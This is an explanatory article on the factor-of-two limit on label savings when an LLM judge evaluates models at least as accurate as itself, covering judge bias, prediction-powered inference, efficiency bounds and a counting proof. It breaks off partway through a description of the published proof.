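# The factor-of-two limit on label savings when AI judges evaluate models at least as accurate as themselves

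## What does it mean to save labels with an AI judge?

An AI judge is a language model that marks the output of another model. It passes or fails an answer to an exam question, picks the better of two chatbot replies, or decides whether a reply is safe. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They adopted it mainly because having people establish the correct marks is slow and expensive, and hard material means paying experts. A judge's marks cost very little, but some are wrong. Statistical methods can use a small number of expert marks to correct a large number of the judge's, and evaluators hope these methods will let them use far fewer expert marks.

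Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can save more than half of the expert labels, however many labels the judge provides. This limit matters most for new models, which may well be better than every model available to judge them.

### The setup

An evaluator wants to know one model's accuracy, b, on a large population of prompts. Each of the model's answers has a true score, s, which is 1 if the answer is right by the ground truth and 0 if it is wrong. The ground truth is whatever the evaluator treats as authoritative, such as an answer key or the majority vote of several experts. The accuracy b is the average of s over the whole population.

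The evaluator pays for n ground-truth labels, each the true score of one answer. The judge gives a verdict, s̃, of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail on each of those n answers and on N unlabelled ones. N is typically much larger than n.

The same notation also applies to benchmarks that aren't exams. In an arena benchmark, where raters compare two models' replies to one prompt, s is 1 if the evaluated model's reply wins, and b is that model's win rate. In a safety benchmark, s is 1 if the reply is safe.

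Because s and s̃ are both yes-or-no quantities, two more numbers are enough to describe how they go together. The true positive rate, p, is the share of right answers that the judge passes. The true negative rate, q, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers, b = 0.9, p = 0.9 and q = 0.7:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
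| Right answers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate, AG, is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the true score. It equals bp + (1−b)q, which in the table is (810 + 70)/1,000, or 88%. The judge bias is the average verdict minus the average true score. It equals the share of false passes minus the share of false fails, (1−q)(1−b) − (1−p)b. In the table that is 3% − 9%, so the judge understates this model's accuracy by 6 percentage points.

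### Why raw verdicts mislead

The easiest way to use a judge is to report the share of answers it passes, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes as common practice. This share is generally a biased estimate of b. Its expected value is (p + q − 1)b + (1 − q), which equals b at every level of accuracy only if the judge is perfect.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked through an example of a judge with the same error rates as in the table, 10% false fails among right answers and 30% false passes among wrong ones. The expected pass share is then 0.6b + 0.3. A model that is right half the time appears to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time. The two kinds of error cancel only when the model is right exactly 75% of the time. Collecting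 more verdicts does not remove this bias. Even a million verdicts would only give a very precise estimate of 84% for the model that is right 90% of the time.

This can matter even if the goal is only to rank models, because in practice p and q vary with the model under evaluation. If they were the same for every model, each model's pass share would be 0.6b + 0.3, which rises with b. A better model would then still get a higher pass share, and only the gaps between models would shrink.

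Dorner and colleagues showed the consequences on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They used the judge's own answers as the answer key, so that a model passed a question whenever it chose the same option as the judge. With Llama 3 70B as judge, which answers 79% of MMLU correctly, they ranked the ten best models on the public leaderboard HELM as of July 2024. The order came out badly scrambled. (Llama 3 70B was itself one of the ten, and a judge that marks by its own answers has to give itself full marks.)

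In one case they could prove that the order turns completely upside down. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the evaluated models are all strictly better than the judge, meaning that each of them is right wherever the judge is right and in some other places too. When the judge is right, the model gives the same answer and passes. When the judge is wrong and the model is right, the answers differ and the model fails. When both are wrong, they must have chosen the same wrong answer, because there is only one, and the model passes again. So the pass share is the judge's accuracy plus the model's error rate:

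average verdict = judge accuracy + 1 − b

If a judge is 80% accurate and shares all of a model's errors, it passes 95% of the answers from a model that is 85% accurate, 90% from one that is 90% accurate, 85% from one that is 95% accurate, and 80% from a perfect model. The pass share falls as the model improves because the judge fails each answer that the model corrects and the judge still gets wrong.

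Real models are not nested this neatly, but Dorner and colleagues based the case on empirical work by Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra, who observed that when one classifier beats another on real data, it is mostly right wherever the weaker one is right. To illustrate the effect, Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on MMLU, to mark Claude Sonnet and fictitious improved versions of it, created by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. The ranking based on GPT-4's marks also differed greatly from the true one.

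More recent measurements show the same pattern. Fiedler estimated p + q − 1 on questions from the related benchmark MMLU-Pro. This quantity is 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information and 1 for a perfect judge. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, the estimate was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference well outside the margin of error. On mathematics the estimates were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. Even there, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, while the raw verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

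A judge with a high agreement rate can still be substantially biased. Disagreements, which are either false passes or false fails, make up a share 1 − AG of all answers, so the bias can lie anywhere between −(1 − AG) and +(1 − AG). On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, AI judges agree with experts about 85% of the time, so a win rate could be off by about 15 points in either direction. Since one model's score may be too high while another's is too low, agreement alone guarantees the right order only for models more than 2(1 − AG) apart. Dorner and colleagues point out that leading models often differ by low single-digit percentages. To guarantee the order of two models 2 points apart from agreement alone, an evaluator would need agreement above 99% for both. This is a worst case, and actual biases are usually smaller, but the evaluator cannot tell how much smaller without labels.

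### Why evaluators ask for an unbiased estimate

An estimator is a rule that turns the data into a guess at b. It is unbiased if its guesses equal b on average, whatever errors the judge makes. One unbiased estimator averages the n labels and ignores the judge. Another, prediction-powered inference (PPI), averages the verdicts and subtracts the judge bias measured on the labelled answers.

Unbiased estimates help an evaluator rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that if the estimate for each model is off, on average, by less than half the smallest true gap between any two models, the ranking is correct with high probability once the evaluator has enough data to make the random error small. An unbiased estimator meets this condition however small the gaps are. But the judge's bias can differ from model to model, so the evaluator needs labels to measure it separately for each one.

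Unbiasedness is sufficient for this purpose but not required. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) accepts some bias in return for less random variation by confining the judge's error rates to ranges estimated from the labelled answers. The paper compares methods by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Its basic method lowered this error by up to about 9% against comparable methods, and a version that sorts answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% against the strongest competitor. Accepting some bias can be worthwhile for someone who wants a single accuracy figure from few labels. It is riskier for ranking models that are nearly tied, because a small bias that differs between them can decide the order.

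### How to measure the saving

Once the estimators under comparison are all unbiased, only their variance separates them. With labels alone the variance is b(1 − b)/n, so doubling the labels halves it. Dorner and colleagues therefore define the sample efficiency factor, τ, as

τ = (variance using labels alone) / (variance using labels and verdicts)

A method with τ = 2 is as precise as using twice as many labels without the judge, so it needs only half as many labels for the same precision. The share of labels saved is 1 − 1/τ, so τ = 1.1 saves about 9%, and saving 90% would take τ = 10. This measure treats the judge's verdicts as free, so the saving in money is smaller if the judge costs a noticeable amount to run.

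A judge that halves the number of labels needed (τ = 2) narrows the confidence interval by only 29% if the number of labels stays the same. The interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so τ = 2 multiplies it by 1/√2, or about 0.71. For the model in the table, which has b = 0.9, 1,000 labels alone give a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points. With a judge that achieves τ = 2, the evaluator could narrow the interval to about ±1.3 or keep it at ±1.9 with only 500 labels. Halving the interval with the same 1,000 labels would require τ = 4.

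### The theorem

Dorner and colleagues proved the following about every unbiased estimator that uses n labelled answers with their verdicts and N further verdicts:

If 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, then τ ≤ 2.

The bound holds for every N. In the table, AG is 0.88 and b is 0.90, which meets the condition. An evaluator with 1,000 labels and a billion verdicts could therefore do no better than one with 2,000 labels and no judge.

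The condition AG ≤ b formalizes "the judge is no more accurate than the model". The match is exact for questions with two possible answers, because the agreement rate is then the judge's own accuracy. With more options, the agreement rate and the judge's accuracy can differ. The other half of the condition, AG ≥ 0.5, rules out judges that are wrong more often than right. Such a judge can be very useful, because an evaluator who discovers that its verdicts are nearly always wrong can reverse them.

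Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt did this work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, with Dorner and Nastl also at ETH Zürich. They first posted the paper on October 17, 2024, and last revised it on January 6, 2026. It became an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, as the institute's *Social Foundations of Computation News* (2025) announced. The title refers to language models, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the kind of judge, so the same limit applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

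The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- True scores and verdicts are both binary, and b, p and q all lie strictly between 0 and 1.
- The evaluator samples at random. The labelled answers and the answers with verdicts only are independent draws from the same population, and the evaluator does not look at the verdicts to decide which answers to label. The conference version left this partly implicit in the wording of the theorem, and Dorner and colleagues spelled it out in the 2026 revision.
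- The estimator is unbiased for all values of b, p and q, which excludes methods like that of Shen and colleagues.
- The evaluator knows nothing in advance about the judge's errors, and does not try to model how they depend on the prompt.

The last assumption carries a lot of weight. Suppose the evaluator somehow knew p and q exactly for the model in question. The formula for the expected pass share could then be run backwards, a correction that Lee and colleagues take from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect diagnostic tests:

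b = (average verdict + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

With the numbers in the table, this gives the true accuracy, (0.84 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.9, without any new labels. But in the theorem's setting, the evaluator has to estimate p and q from the same n labels it could have used to measure b directly.

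## Why does the judge's correlation with the truth limit the saving?

An evaluator who doesn't know the judge's error rates can still use prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023. It takes the average verdict on the N unlabelled answers and subtracts the judge bias, as measured on the n labelled ones:

PPI estimate = (average of s̃ on the unlabelled answers) − (average of s̃ − s on the labelled answers)

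This estimate is unbiased. If v is the share of all answers in the population that the judge passes, then in expectation the average verdict is v and the average difference is v − b, so subtracting the difference from the verdict gives b. In the earlier example, where b = 0.9, p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, that is 0.84 − (−0.06) = 0.90. This holds for any judge, even one that tosses a coin, as long as the labelled and unlabelled answers are random draws from the same population.

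A bad judge costs precision instead. The two averages come from separate answers, so their variances add:

variance of PPI = Var(s̃)/N + Var(s̃ − s)/n

More verdicts shrink Var(s̃)/N towards zero but don't change Var(s̃ − s)/n. In the example, the difference s̃ − s is +1 for the 3% of answers that are false passes, −1 for the 9% that are false fails, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.1164, while the variance of the true score alone is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So even with unlimited verdicts from a judge that agrees with the truth on 88% of answers, PPI has 29% more variance than the plain average of the labels.

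### Giving the verdicts less weight

The remedy is to use the verdicts only as much as they deserve. Tuned PPI (PPI++ in the literature) multiplies them by a weight, λ:

tuned estimate = (average of s on the labelled answers) + λ × (average of s̃ on the unlabelled answers − average of s̃ on the labelled answers)

With λ = 0 the estimate is the plain average of the labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original PPI estimate. The two averages of s̃ have the same expected value, so the bracketed term is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for every fixed λ.

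The bracket helps because it shows whether the labelled sample is unusual. Suppose the judge passes 84% of the unlabelled answers but 86% of the labelled ones. The labelled sample then probably contains slightly too many right answers, so its average true score is a little high. With λ = 0.4, tuned PPI lowers the estimate by 0.8 points.

Both ideas are much older than language models. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians know PPI as the difference estimator and tuned PPI as the generalized regression estimator.

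The best λ depends on the covariance between true score and verdict, which measures how strongly they move together. For yes-or-no quantities it is the share of answers that are both right and passed, minus the share that would be if the two were unrelated. In the example this is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.054. The variance of the tuned estimate is

Var(s)/n − 2λ Cov(s, s̃)/n + λ² Var(s̃) (1/n + 1/N)

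As a function of λ this is a parabola, and setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

λ = Cov(s, s̃) / [(1 + n/N) Var(s̃)]

The squared correlation, ρ², is Cov(s, s̃)² / [Var(s) Var(s̃)]. Putting the best λ back into the variance gives

variance of tuned PPI = (Var(s)/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

Var(s)/n is the variance with labels alone, so the sample efficiency factor is

τ = 1 / [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

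As N grows, n/N goes to zero and τ approaches 1/(1 − ρ²). The share of labels saved, 1 − 1/τ, then approaches ρ². A judge whose squared correlation with the truth is 0.5 can therefore save at most half the labels. Saving 90% would take a squared correlation of 0.9, or a correlation of about 0.95.

For the judge in the example, ρ² = 0.054²/(0.09 × 0.1344), or about 0.24. The best weight with unlimited verdicts is about 0.40. The table compares this judge with one at ρ² = 0.5, the maximum for a judge no more accurate than the model.

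| Verdicts on unlabelled answers | τ for ρ² = 0.5 | τ for the example judge |
|---|---|---|
| N = n | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| N = 10n | 1.83 | 1.28 |
| N = 100n | 1.98 | 1.31 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.32 |

Ten verdicts per label achieve most of the saving that unlimited verdicts could. Since verdicts are cheap enough to make N large, ρ² is nearly always the practical limit on the saving.

### What more verdicts cannot provide

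The limit is easier to understand if one sorts the answers by verdict. In the example the judge passes 84% of answers, and 810/840 of those, or 96.4%, are right. It fails 16%, and 90/160 of those, or 56.3%, are right. These two percentages are the values of the recalibrated verdict, R: the probability that an answer is right, given what the judge said. Call them R₁ for a pass and R₀ for a fail. The model's accuracy is then

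b = v R₁ + (1 − v) R₀

With unlimited verdicts, the evaluator knows v exactly, but still needs labels to find out how many of the passed answers are right and how many of the failed ones are.

The variance of the true score splits in the same way. One part comes from the difference between the groups: passed answers are right more often than failed ones. The rest comes from variation inside the groups, where some answers are right and others wrong although the judge gave them the same verdict. The variation inside the groups is

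0.84 × 0.964 × 0.036 + 0.16 × 0.563 × 0.437 ≈ 0.068

Variance within the groups makes up 76% of the total of 0.09. The other 24%, which equals ρ², is variance between the groups. The judge's verdicts can remove the uncertainty that comes from the difference between groups, but only buying more labels reduces the uncertainty from variance within them. More than half of the within-group variance comes from the few answers the judge fails, because right and wrong answers are almost evenly mixed there.

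### Why no unbiased method does better

Tuned PPI is one way of combining labels with verdicts, and no other unbiased method that uses only the true scores and verdicts can give a more precise estimate from the same data. Dorner and colleagues proved this by showing that the variance of tuned PPI equals the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates.

The Cramér–Rao bound uses Fisher information, which measures how much an observation can be expected to narrow down an unknown number. Data carry more information about the unknown when a small change in it would have a larger effect on how likely the data are. Information from independent observations adds up. When there is a single unknown, the bound is one divided by the total information, and no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance.

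With labels alone, each label has information 1/[b(1 − b)] about b, so n labels have n/[b(1 − b)], and the lower bound on the variance is b(1 − b)/n. The plain average of the labels has exactly this variance, so improving on it requires more data.

Verdicts bring in two more unknowns, p and q. Together with b they determine the probability of everything the evaluator can observe. A labelled answer has four possible outcomes:

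| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | bp | b(1 − p) |
| Wrong answer | (1 − b)(1 − q) | (1 − b)q |

An unlabelled answer has only two possible outcomes, a pass with probability v = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q) and a fail with probability 1 − v. The data contain no further structure that a better estimator could use.

If the evaluator knew p and q, the information about b in each unlabelled verdict would be (p + q − 1)²/[v(1 − v)]. In the example, this is 2.7, compared with 11.1 for a label, so each verdict would be worth 24% of a label, which is equal to ρ².

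The evaluator cannot interpret the pass share without knowing p and q. A rise from 84% to 85%, for example, could come from a 1.7-point rise in the model's accuracy, a 1.1-point rise in the judge's true positive rate, or a 10-point fall in its true negative rate. Unlabelled verdicts provide only one number, v, which depends on the three unknowns b, p and q. The Cramér–Rao bound for b must therefore account for all three jointly.

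Dorner and colleagues wrote the information about b, p and q as a three-by-three matrix and inverted it with the help of computer algebra. The entry for b in the inverse is the bound. A change of variables leads to the same result by hand. Instead of b, p and q, describe the population by v, R₁ and R₀. Each set of three numbers determines the other, so the bound for b stays the same, but now each piece of data bears on only one unknown:

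- All n + N verdicts bear on v, and the smallest possible variance for it is v(1 − v)/(n + N).
- The labelled answers that the judge passed, nv of them on average, bear on R₁, with smallest variance R₁(1 − R₁)/(nv).
- The labelled answers that the judge failed, n(1 − v) on average, bear on R₀, with smallest variance R₀(1 − R₀)/[n(1 − v)].

A small change in v moves b by R₁ − R₀ times as much. A small change in R₁ moves it by v times as much, and one in R₀ by 1 − v times as much. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by its variance and adding up gives the bound for b:

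(R₁ − R₀)² v(1 − v)/(n + N) + [v R₁(1 − R₁) + (1 − v) R₀(1 − R₀)]/n

The quantity (R₁ − R₀)² v(1 − v) is the variance between the groups, ρ² Var(s). The square bracket is the variance inside the groups, (1 − ρ²) Var(s). The bound is therefore

Var(s) × [ρ²/(n + N) + (1 − ρ²)/n]

This rearranges into the variance of tuned PPI. It also shows that the verdicts let the evaluator average one part of the true score, the part the judge predicts, over all n + N answers. The evaluator still has to average the rest over the n labelled ones.

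The formula for τ assumes the evaluator uses the best weight λ, which meets the bound but depends on b, p and q. The evaluator doesn't know these values and has to estimate λ from the data, so real methods fall somewhat short of the bound.

### Comparing the methods evaluators use

The proof by Dorner and colleagues covers only estimators that are exactly unbiased. Several standard methods are slightly biased in small samples, including the Rogan–Gladen correction with estimated error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same limit with an argument that also covers these methods but holds only for large samples.

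The argument uses semiparametric efficiency theory, which deals with estimators whose error in large samples behaves like an average of one small contribution from each observation. The formula for that contribution is called the estimator's influence function. Of all the possible influence functions for a given problem, the efficient one has the smallest variance, and no estimator of this type can have a lower variance than that in large samples.

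To apply the efficient influence function to an AI judge, the evaluator first replaces each verdict with the recalibrated verdict, which in the example is 0.964 for a pass and 0.563 for a fail. The evaluator then averages these values over all answers and adds the average remaining error on the labelled ones. R₁ and R₀ are unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate them from the labelled answers.

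Tuned PPI does the same thing by weighting the verdicts. With unlimited verdicts, the best weight is R₁ − R₀, which is 0.964 − 0.563 = 0.40 in the example. Each verdict is either yes or no, so a single weight is enough to set the distance between the two values correctly. The original PPI sets that distance to 1, which would be right only for a perfect judge.

Maximum likelihood also reaches the limit. It picks the values of b, p and q that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Chen and colleagues showed that tuned PPI, maximum likelihood and the efficient-influence-function estimator all have the same variance in large samples when scores and verdicts are binary. The original PPI has a larger variance, and the Rogan–Gladen correction has a larger one still, for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing (p + q > 1).

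For the example judge with unlimited verdicts, their formulas give the following:

| Method | Variance × n | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned PPI, maximum likelihood, efficient influence function | 0.068 | 1.32 |
| Labels alone | 0.090 | 1.00 |
| Original PPI | 0.116 | 0.77 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.283 | 0.32 |

An evaluator using the Rogan–Gladen correction would need about three times as many labels as one who ignored the judge. The correction divides by p + q − 1, which magnifies every error in the estimated rates. When p and q are both 0.6, it divides by 0.2, which multiplies the variance by 25.

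Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction beats using labels alone. If p = q and verdicts are unlimited, both rates must be above about 0.85 even for a model that is right half the time. When both rates are 0.9, the correction helps only if the model's accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from the website Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

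Chen and colleagues checked their ranking of the methods in simulations. Each run contained 2,000 answers, of which 20, 100 or 200 on average had labels. The model's accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's true positive and true negative rates were 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. They repeated every combination 1,000 times and compared the widths of 90% confidence intervals for judges with p = q:

- Tuned PPI and the efficient-influence-function estimator had nearly identical intervals, the shortest of all.
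- Maximum likelihood intervals were slightly wider.
- Intervals from the original PPI were wider again. Those from tuned PPI were typically 35–55% narrower.
- Rogan–Gladen intervals were 3 to 15 times as wide as those from tuned PPI, and roughly 10 times as wide when p and q were both 0.6.

These judges were fairly weak, so the gaps between the methods were larger than they would be with a good judge, and with a perfect judge all the methods coincide. Still, the methods ranked in the order the theory predicts, and Chen and colleagues found the same order on votes from Chatbot Arena.

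The Rogan–Gladen correction has a clear advantage when the labelled answers come from a different population than the answers under evaluation, for example because the evaluator collected the labels earlier. Lee and colleagues considered this case. Suppose p = 0.9 and q = 0.7 in both populations, but the model is right 75% of the time on the labelled answers and 50% of the time on the new ones. On the labelled answers the judge's two kinds of error cancel, so the original PPI subtracts nothing and reports 60% for the new answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 50%, apart from random error, because it only needs p and q to stay the same. That is a strong condition when the labels come from another model's answers, since p and q often differ between models. The factor-of-two theorem assumes a single population, so this advantage does not affect it.

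*A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (Xu, Witten and Shojaie, 2025) derives a more general limit for any study that combines a labelled sample with an unlabelled one. It applies to averages, regression coefficients and many other quantities, with PPI as a special case. When the evaluator knows the distribution of the unlabelled data exactly, the smallest possible variance falls by the part that those data can predict. For accuracy, with the verdict as the only unlabelled data, this leaves (1 − ρ²) Var(s)/n, the same limit as before. The predictable part could be larger if the evaluator used the prompts as well as the verdicts to predict the true score.

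### The cost of estimating the weight

With a large sample of labels, tuned PPI is safe to use with any judge, because a useless judge gets a weight close to zero. When there are too few labels to measure accuracy well, the evaluator still has to estimate the weight from those same labels, and the error in the weight adds variance.

Mani and colleagues calculated this added variance exactly for unlimited verdicts. They studied a version that splits the labels into two halves, uses each half to choose the weight for the other, and averages the two estimates. Splitting the labels keeps the estimate unbiased. If the verdicts are unrelated to the true scores, the variance with n labels is 1 + 2/(n − 2) times what it would be with labels alone, an increase of 11% with 20 labels and 2% with 100.

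For a judge whose verdicts do carry information, tuned PPI loses to labels alone when the cost of estimating the weight exceeds the gain from using it. This is certain to happen if the average squared error in the estimated covariance is larger than the squared covariance itself. When scores and verdicts both follow a bell curve, the condition becomes very simple. Tuned PPI with split labels beats labels alone only if

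|ρ| > 1/√(n/2 − 2)

With 20 labels the correlation has to exceed 0.35, and with 100 labels 0.14. Mani and colleagues suggest this as a rule of thumb, but for yes-or-no scores it can be too optimistic. The example judge has a correlation of 0.49, so by this rule 14 labels would be enough. Their exact formula puts the break-even point at about 34:

| Labels | τ for the example judge, with split labels and unlimited verdicts |
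|---|---|
| 20 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 |
| Large-sample limit | 1.32 |

The break-even point comes late here because only 10% of the answers are wrong. A sample of 20 contains about two wrong answers, which is very little evidence for estimating how the verdicts relate to the truth.

Real data can also require more labels than the rule suggests. Mani and colleagues drew small samples from a dataset of protein predictions by the AI system AlphaFold. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels, so the rule would require only 8 labels, but tuned PPI with split labels began to beat labels alone at around 20 labels.

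Many evaluators don't split the labels and instead use all of them both to choose the weight and to compute the estimate. On the AlphaFold data, this tended to give a smaller average error, and it began to help at around 10 labels. But it makes the estimate slightly biased. For the example judge, the bias is about 1.4 points with 20 labels and 0.03 points with 1,000.

The more serious problem is that the usual formula for confidence intervals treats the estimated weight as if it were known in advance. Mani and colleagues proved that the variance it gives is therefore always lower than the variance reported for labels alone, even when the verdicts are pure noise. As a result, an evaluator with few labels will always appear to have saved labels. On the AlphaFold data with 20 labels, these narrower intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the intervals from split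 labels or from labels alone.

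## Why is the limit a factor of two when the judge is no better than the model?

With unlimited verdicts, τ is at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance that remains within the groups of passed and failed answers. So τ ≤ 2 follows if at least half the variance remains whenever 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b. Dorner and colleagues proved this with calculus. A shorter proof uses only counting and gives a slightly stronger bound, τ ≤ 2b.

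### Where the variance comes from

Take any group of m answers and call the share of right answers R. The true score of an answer drawn from the group has variance R(1 − R), so the group as a whole accounts for mR(1 − R). Since m(1 − R) is the number of wrong answers in the group, this means that

variance from a group = (number of wrong answers) × (share of right answers)

Each wrong answer therefore contributes an amount equal to the share of right answers in its group. A wrong answer in a group that is 90% right contributes 0.9, and one in a group that is 20% right contributes 0.2.

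In the running example there are 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Without a judge they form a single group that is 90% right, so the wrong answers contribute 100 × 0.9 = 90. The judge splits them into two groups:

| Group | Wrong answers | Share of right answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 30 | 0.964 | 28.9 |
| Failed | 70 | 0.563 | 39.4 |
| Total | 100 | | 68.3 |

Dividing 90 by 68.3 gives τ = 1.32, as before. The number of wrong answers is the same with and without the judge, so it cancels out of the ratio:

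τ = b / (average of R over the wrong answers)

A large saving therefore requires a judge that puts most of the wrong answers in a group with few right answers, which a judge with AG ≤ b cannot do.

### The counting proof

The model accuracy b and the agreement rate AG overlap. Both include the right answers that the judge passes. To these, b adds the right answers that the judge fails, while AG adds the wrong answers that the judge fails. The difference between them depends only on the failed answers:

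b − AG = (share of answers that are right and failed) − (share that are wrong and failed) = (1 − v)(2R₀ − 1)

In the example, the difference is 9% − 7% = 2%, which matches 0.90 − 0.88. The difference is zero or positive exactly when R₀ ≥ 1/2, so AG ≤ b means that at least half of the answers the judge marks wrong are actually right (90 of 160 in the example).

At least half of the answers the judge passes are right too. When the judge fails an answer, its verdict agrees with the truth only if the answer is wrong, which happens at most half the time. If its verdicts on passed answers agreed with the truth less than half the time, the overall agreement rate would be below 0.5, which the theorem excludes. A verdict on a passed answer agrees with the truth when the answer is right, so R₁ ≥ 1/2. In the example, the verdict agrees with the truth for 43.8% of the failed answers and 96.4% of the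 passed ones.

Every wrong answer is therefore in a group where at least half the answers are right, so it contributes at least 1/2 to the variance. In the example, the 100 wrong answers must contribute at least 50, and they contribute 68.3.

The same step in symbols is R(1 − R) ≥ (1 − R)/2, which holds whenever R ≥ 1/2. The average of R over all answers is b, so averaging both sides gives

variance within the groups ≥ (1 − b)/2

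The variance without the judge is b(1 − b). Dividing it by the smallest amount that can remain gives the bound:

τ ≤ b(1 − b) / [(1 − b)/2] = 2b

Since b is less than 1, τ is less than 2. Equivalently, the squared correlation ρ² is at most 1 − 1/(2b), which is always less than 1/2.

In the example, the bound is 1.8 and the actual factor is 1.32. Most of the shortfall comes from the 30 wrong answers that the judge passes, which contribute 0.964 each, almost twice the minimum. The 70 wrong answers that it fails contribute 0.563 each, close to the minimum.

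Without the condition AG ≤ b, the argument fails at its first step. Suppose a better judge fails 100 of the same 1,000 answers, of which 80 are wrong and 20 are right, and passes the other 900, of which 20 are wrong. It agrees with the truth on 96% of the answers. The 80 wrong answers it fails are in a group that is 20% right, so they contribute 0.2 each, or 16 in total. The 20 wrong answers it passes are in a group that is 97.8% right, so they contribute 0.978 each, or 19.6 in total. The overall total falls from 90 to 35.6, which gives τ = 2.53.

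The bound 2b is noticeably lower than 2 for models of moderate accuracy:

| Model accuracy (b) | Highest possible τ if 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b | Largest share of labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 49% |

The only assumption about the judge in the last row is that it agrees with the truth on at most 99% of answers. A judge can therefore agree with the truth on 99% of answers and still save less than half the labels.

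### A judge that passes everything

A program that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth whenever the model is right, so its agreement rate is b. Its verdicts are all the same, so they carry no information and save no labels. The condition AG ≤ b means that the real judge agrees with the truth no more often than this program does.

Dorner and colleagues explain that high agreement does not ensure a large saving because predictors without any signal, such as constant ones, can also reach high agreement. They compare this to accuracy in classification, which is misleading when one class is much more common than the other. If 95% of a model's answers are right, a judge with 94% agreement does worse than a judge that passes every answer, which would reach 95%.

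A judge that doesn't beat this program can still be useful. The judge in the running example has an agreement rate of 88%, two points below the program's 90%, but it can save 24% of the labels. Its verdicts change the chance that an answer is right, which is 96.4% after a pass and 56.3% after a fail. But the best guess about any single answer is still "right" after either verdict, because both percentages are above 50%. The factor of two comes from this 50% threshold. If no verdict can lower the chance that an answer is right below 50%, every wrong answer still contributes at least 1/2, and it contributed at most 1 before the verdict.

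This view also shows what the other half of the condition, AG ≥ 0.5, is for. It ensures that R₁ ≥ 1/2, but a weaker requirement would be enough. By the same kind of subtraction as before,

b − (1 − AG) = v(2R₁ − 1)

so R₁ ≥ 1/2 exactly when AG ≥ 1 − b. The bound τ ≤ 2b therefore holds for every agreement rate between 1 − b and b. For a model that is 90% accurate, that means anywhere from 10% to 90%. A judge with an agreement rate of 30%, for instance, becomes one with 70% if the evaluator reverses its verdicts, and that is still below 90%. Only a judge that is wrong more than 90% of the time would escape the bound.

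The theorem does not cover models that are wrong more often than right, since 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b is impossible when b is below 0.5. The counting proof does cover them if the roles of right and wrong answers are swapped. The baseline is then a program that marks every answer wrong, which agrees with the truth at rate 1 − b, and the bound becomes τ ≤ 2(1 − b) for agreement rates between b and 1 − b. For example, if a model is right 30% of the time and the judge's agreement rate is 65%, τ cannot exceed 1.4, even though the agreement rate is more than twice the model's accuracy, because marking every answer wrong would give 70% agreement.

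Mathematically, the limit depends on how the judge compares with the better of two constant verdicts, "always pass" and "always fail". When the model is right at least half the time, the better one is "always pass". Its agreement rate equals the model's accuracy, so the theorem can be stated as a comparison between the judge and the model.

### The published proof

Dorner and colleagues reach ρ² ≤ 1/2 by searching for the judge with the highest squared correlation. They describe each case by three numbers: the true negative rate q, the agreement rate AG, and the gap b − AG between model accuracy and agreement. The true positive rate then follows from the definition of agreement:

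p = [AG − (1 − b)q] / b

The first step of the proof is to hold AG and the gap fixed and vary q. The slope of ρ² is zero at two values of q. At one of them, ρ² is 0, its lowest possible value. The other value of q is negative, so no judge can have it. Since ρ² is continuous between q = 0 and q = 1, its maximum must be at one of these two ends.

At q = 0, the judge passes every wrong answer and fails only correct ones. For a fixed gap, ρ² falls as agreement rises, so it is highest at AG = 0.5. Across all gaps, the maximum is 1/9, at b = 0.75.

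At q = 1, the judge fails every wrong answer, and all its errors are false fails. The best gap now depends on the agreement rate:

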